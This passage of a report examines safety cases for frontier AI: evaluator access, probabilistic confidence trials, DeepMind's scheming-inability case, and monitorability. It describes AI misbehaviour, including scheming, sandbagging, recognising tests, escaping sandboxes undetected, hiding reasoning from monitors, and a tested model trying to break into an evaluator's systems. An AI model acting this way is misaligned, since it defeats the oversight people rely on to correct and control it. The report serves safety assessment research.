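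New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's approach to published frameworks. It likewise doesn't set a required level of confidence.

The developers' own frameworks do little to fill this gap. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

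Two of the most common weaknesses bear directly on confidence. Companies generally did not set numerical limits on acceptable risk, and without such a limit, nobody can calculate how much doubt about a claim is too much. They also lacked a systematic way to look for unknown risks, so their lists of hazards may be incomplete. However, the scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, not how well they assess any particular model.

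### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers can correct an overconfident rating only if they see the evidence and can publish what they find. METR's early reviews had limits on both access and publication. For the March 2026 review, METR saw an unredacted report and asked more than two dozen questions, but Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the only redaction was METR's rewording of one passage to reveal less about training.

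The veto still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They say they made small changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions. Readers have to trust the reviewers on this, and would never learn of a review that the company had blocked.

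The terms then changed. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

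The November review of automated R&D shows why access is important. METR worked with a private version of the report and extensive internal data, and it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the models might have crossed the threshold. It also described every redaction important to its conclusions, so readers can tell where they have to trust METR.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. With a delay, a review of one frontier model could appear only after the company has moved on to the next.

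These evaluators are much better placed than the Nimrod's independent adviser, who signed off the safety case without reading the reports. They are less independent than a nuclear inspector, because the companies grant their access and they cannot order a company to stop using a model. METR also works with Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect reviews at both. METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined several companies' internal AI systems together to assess whether they had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for each company to release a model.

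## Trials of claim-by-claim confidence on frontier AI systems

The risk ratings that AI companies publish rarely show how confident anyone is in each claim behind them. Two groups of researchers have tried to assess this confidence by applying Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, to safety cases for frontier AI. One group gave each claim a probability, while the other graded the evidence for each claim in words and declined to give an overall figure.

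### Probabilities for a cyber-misuse case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues, starts from a published template for an "inability" argument, meaning an argument that an AI system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, in this case cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Its two subclaims are that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack.

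Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the template relies on detecting them after release. Barrett, Fox and colleagues illustrate this part of the template with invented details. In their example, the developer has seven days to notice a new type of attack and take the model offline, and past attacks suggest that the damage in that time would stay below $1 billion. To meet the deadline, the developer must complete three steps, each with its own subclaim.

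| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The sideclaim for the last step is that a drill of the shutdown procedure resembled a real emergency. Multiplying the two confidences in each row gives the result.

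Multiplying the three results gives a confidence of 21.8%. A further sideclaim, that the steps follow one another without delay, has 80% confidence and lowers the figure to 17%. Adding up the doubts instead gives a confidence of zero, because 52%, 19% and 44% total more than 100%.

The product rule assumes that the subclaims are independent. The paper doubts this because the same team and budget may support all three steps. A company that neglects detection probably neglects shutdown drills too. If the failures overlap in this way, confidence in the seven-day claim is higher than 17%, though it can't exceed the 48% for detection.

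These inputs are invented, so the results are not evidence about a real model. The paper also works backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. Each of the claim's seven elements (the three pieces of evidence and the four sideclaims) would need about 99.3% confidence under either rule. In an argument with 100 elements, each would need about 99.95%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues think such high confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially for forecasts, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable product.

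The numbers were more useful for deciding which doubt, or defeater, to investigate first. One defeater in the example is that past attackers have gone undetected for weeks, and another is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Refuting the doubt about detection would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about managers would raise it only to 20%. Each defeater's score is the sum of this gain and the probability that the defeater is justified, divided by the effort needed to investigate it. The doubt about detection scores 1.38 and the doubt about managers scores 0.85.

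This formula can give odd results. A defeater that was 90% likely to be justified but had no effect on the top claim would score 1.5 if it took the same effort as the doubt about detection, so the team would investigate it first. Giving more weight to the gain, which the method permits, reduces the problem. Multiplying the gain by the probability instead of adding them would remove it.

### Language models as a panel of experts

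Barrett, Fox and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to try to produce probabilities that outsiders could reproduce. In this method, experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. It stopped once its estimates were close together, or after five rounds. The final average gave the most weight to the simulated experts that changed their answers least.

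The researchers tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. If 40% of the events happened, someone who answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's answers were less extreme than the human forecasts, so its good calibration may partly reflect caution.

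The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to be justified. It gave 19% to the possibility that models scheme to get round the fine-tuning testers use to bring out their abilities. It gave each of the other seven between 62% and 73%, although they covered problems as different as victims keeping attacks secret and evaluators choosing biased tasks under pressure. The panel may have given similar estimates to any doubt that sounded plausible.

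Ten repetitions of the procedure gave similar figures, which shows only that the method is consistent. Fifty copies of one model share the same blind spots. The Metaculus questions were also not about the safety of AI systems, whereas Cooke's method for testing experts would have used questions from the relevant field. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini and might do better, but they would need to be tested in the same way.

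For now, the authors expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with help from language models. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the probabilities are useful for comparing arguments but not as absolute measures of confidence. They suggest that future safety cases could include a probability in the top claim, for example that the chance of cyber misuse causing more than a stated loss is below a stated figure. The developer would then argue for a definite claim instead of the absence of "unacceptable" risk.

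### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (enough knowledge of itself and its surroundings to use them for its own ends). DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both abilities and concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

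Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind. Following Leveson's advice, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. (Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review isn't an independent test of the method.)

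The reviewers judged the likelihood ratio of the evidence for each claim, but gave it in words.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the ability that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
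| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence was better for claims about the tests than for claims about what the model could do in use. The most informative stealth tests required the model to cover its tracks or get past a monitor. Failure in a longer strategy test was less informative, because a stealthy model could fail it through poor planning.

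The 11 awareness tests also covered a narrow range. In nine of them, the model had to work out that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. A model might fail all nine because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, but a deployed model might gather information about its surroundings over many.

The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, which was its reason for thinking an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. Software failures have caused major damage without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

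The CrowdStrike example is a good objection because a single bad change got past ordinary controls and did enormous damage. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they count more against DeepMind's broad claim about oversight than against its narrower argument about scheming.

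DeepMind's wording also differed between the text and the diagram. The paper's abstract described the models as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, while the top claim in the diagram was that the model "could not" cause it, with no level of confidence given.

### Why the reviewers gave no overall confidence

The reviewers did not try to calculate confidence in DeepMind's top claim. In Assurance 2.0 this step comes last, and DeepMind's safety case still had gaps in its logic and unresolved defeaters. DeepMind also had not stated how much confidence the decision required, so there was no standard for judging a figure.

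It was also unclear what the figure would have referred to, because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or specified which tools the model would have. "Internal deployment" could have meant use only within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Two assessors could therefore both have given 80% while thinking of very different systems.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues avoided numbers for the individual claims too. They thought the necessary probabilities would be highly subjective, and the pieces of evidence overlapped. More precise arithmetic also would not settle the main dispute, which was whether the tests measured the right abilities. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so helped them examine the tests from different angles, but they did not find the resulting grades directly useful.

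The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind meant its safety case only as research, so they applied the standards for a deployment decision. If it was only research, the review may be too strict. DeepMind had already published ten of the 20 defeaters that the reviewers list. This is good evidence for publishing the argument as well as the rating, since outsiders could see the company's own doubts and add ten more.

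### Whether safety cases suit frontier AI

The reviewers' broadest objection, which applies to every developer, is that tests show what a model did in particular situations, while a claim that it is unable to do something covers every relevant situation. They cite Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2025) to argue that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes decision about a "black box", a system whose inner workings nobody understands well enough.

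British nuclear inspectors put code analysis ahead of testing, but engineers can't yet analyse a frontier model that way. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered safeguards. This works best where a simple device can detect danger, as at Sizewell B. It is harder for a general-purpose model, because no simple device can distinguish a harmless chemistry answer from a dangerous one.

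In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most AI safety cases start too late. Developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because they found no serious problem. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, trust an aircraft because of careful decisions throughout its design as well as successful test flights. They argue that a safety case for AI should therefore cover choices made before and during training, and continue until the developer retires the system.

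Feakins and colleagues also point out a problem with calculating the risk of extreme harm. Engineers usually calculate risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny doubt about a safety claim makes the risk infinite, and no system could pass. They would use the ALARP principle, which allows an operator to stop reducing a risk when further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

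Other critics doubt that developers will produce rigorous safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues respond to the view that safety cases for AI have bad "epistemic effects" because they encourage a company to argue for a conclusion instead of collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case brings together evidence about risk throughout development. But the Nimrod safety case shows that a company can produce an impressive document without doing that work.

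OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it wrote that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This would bring the argument into the training stage, as Feakins and colleagues want. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

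There is still a more modest case for writing safety cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, adopted them as a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have published "sketches" and templates, including the cyber template that Barrett, Fox and colleagues used. These early versions are useful mainly for identifying what nobody yet knows. The cyber template came with eight defeaters, and later work from AISI listed open questions such as how far current training encourages models to deceive.

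The two trials support this modest argument better than they support using safety cases to approve a model. Neither trial produced a figure that a regulator could rely on, but both identified specific work that would reduce doubt, such as testing the shutdown procedure under pressure or awareness across several sessions.

### Safety cases that expire

An inability claim is unusually short-lived because developers are trying to give their models many of the abilities it rules out. Planning well and understanding its surroundings make a model a better product, but also better able to scheme. DeepMind expected its safety case to cover immediate successors within four months. The outside review took three months, so a developer that waited for such a review would have little time left to use the result.

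Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to define in advance when a safety case stops being valid. The limits would cover the model's version, use and capabilities. Developers would also list events that require a new assessment, such as a sudden improvement in test results, and use data from the system's operation to update the list of hazards.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that researchers could also use indicators gathered while a system is in service to update the probability of each claim. But they warn that monitoring may miss the harms that nobody foresaw. It would therefore be safer to let these indicators lower confidence automatically but require a person to justify raising it.

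### AI tests and the conditions for nuclear tests

AI evaluations meet few of the conditions that British nuclear regulators set for statistical tests.

Tests in the nuclear industry have to be a random sample of realistic demands, but AI developers usually choose tasks they think will reveal a dangerous ability. Developers don't know how often users will make each kind of request, and malicious users look for requests that the testers missed.

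There should also be enough tests to support the claim. Even if the 11 awareness tests were a random sample and none had revealed dangerous behaviour, we could be 95% confident only that such behaviour occurs on fewer than about 24% of similar tasks. Counting the nine similar tests as one would leave only three tests and raise the figure to 63%. The comparison is rough, because the tests are meant to detect an ability, not measure a failure rate. A single success can prove that a model has an ability, but no number of failures can prove that it doesn't.

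Independence is easier to achieve in one respect, because testers can start each session with the model in the same state. But many deployed systems keep notes or memories between sessions, so one task can affect the next.

The tested configuration should match the one in use. DeepMind's stealth evaluations mainly tested the model itself, without all the tools and monitors it might have in service. Testers sometimes have good reason to change the configuration, for instance when they turn off safeguards to find out what a model can do. The result supports a claim about the model's abilities, but not about the failure rate of the whole system.

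Testers also need a reliable oracle, meaning a way to tell whether a system behaved correctly in a test. AISI uses a monitor to detect models that cheat in its evaluations. It checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had found, but still treats the monitor's results as a lower bound because it may miss some cases. One cyber test was impossible to solve because of a mistake, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt was discovered through a security alert.

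Finally, behaviour in tests has to represent behaviour in service. Unlike a reactor's computer, an AI model may recognise a test and respond differently. It may also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The oracle can then correctly mark every answer as a failure, and the testers can still draw the wrong conclusion about what the model can do. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out.

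### How a claim about monitoring lost support

Many arguments that an AI system is safe include the claim that a monitor would catch a model that tried to do harm. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the first one's actions, its written reasoning or both. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) call the ability to monitor models this way a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases.

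In May 2026, AISI published a study of how this kind of oversight could get worse, based on 25 expert interviews and introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December, AISI had test results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

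Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which affects monitors that read it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

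AISI also tested a monitor that had access only to a model's actions. Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computer environments). In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of attempts, and a newer model that AISI did not identify did so in 32%.

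The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If those runs count as safe, the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The 45% is the relevant figure for a claim that the sandbox and monitor will stop a model that does try, since that is the situation a monitor is for. The 16% is relevant to a claim that the model won't escape when told to.

Suppose a developer had claimed that at least 85% of escape attempts would fail or trigger an alarm. Results for earlier models were consistent with this claim, but the proportion fell to 55% for Mythos 5.2 in the weakest sandbox. In Assurance 2.0, that result would be a defeater, leaving the claim and every claim above it unsupported. The developer might still be able to defend a narrower claim about stronger sandboxes, since the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

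The developer could also add a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. But models are getting better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down, so this second line of evidence is weakening at the same time. Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. A developer that multiplied its doubts about the two monitors, as if those doubts were independent, would be overconfident.

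AISI still considers monitoring useful, and its sandbox tests don't show how often models try to escape in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) explains that monitoring is important because developers cannot yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended. A developer therefore can't easily make up for doubt about its monitor by claiming that the model would never misbehave.

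### A risk rating divided into four claims

The following example shows how a developer could state its confidence claim by claim. **All the numbers are invented.** A company plans to use a new model internally for three months and rates the risk of the model secretly causing a catastrophe as "very low".

| Claim | Confidence | Basis | Chief doubt | Event that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
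| A. The model has no lasting dangerous goals | 90% | Behavioural tests and a review of its training | The model may recognise tests and behave better in them | The model behaves differently when it has signs that a test is under way |
| B. The model cannot carry out complex sabotage | 80% | Tests on long tasks and reports from staff | The tests may not bring out its full ability | The model gets new tools or exceeds a set score on long tasks |
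| C. Monitors would catch serious sabotage in time | 70% | Exercises in which staff make the model attempt sabotage | Real attempts may be subtler than the exercises | More than 15% of attempts in an exercise succeed unnoticed |
| D. The system in use has the same tools and safeguards as the tested one | 95% | Regular checks of settings and access | Some users may bypass the safeguards | Anyone finds use of the model outside the safeguards |

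If the company wants to know whether all four claims are true, and treats them as independent, it should multiply them:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 48%

But any one of A, B and C would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. A model without dangerous goals won't attempt sabotage, a model without the ability can't carry it out, and a good monitor will stop it in time. The company can therefore multiply the doubts about these three claims. It still needs D, because otherwise its evidence describes a different system:

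(1 − 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30) × 0.95 = 94%

The same four judgements give 48% confidence that every claim is true and 94% confidence that the argument against a catastrophe holds. A company that published only one of these figures would have to explain what it measures.

Now suppose a new exercise lowers confidence in C from 70% to 40%. Confidence that all four claims are true falls to 27%, but confidence that the argument holds is still about 94%. A company that looked only at the second figure might leave its rating unchanged even though its monitor had become much less reliable.

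That would be reasonable only if the result had no bearing on A and B. A model that can evade the monitor may also be better at recognising tests, which would weaken the evidence about its goals, and it may be more capable than the company thought. If the company therefore also lowers A to 70% and B to 50%, confidence that the argument holds falls from about 94% to 86%. Most of that drop comes from lowering confidence in claims that the exercise did not test directly.
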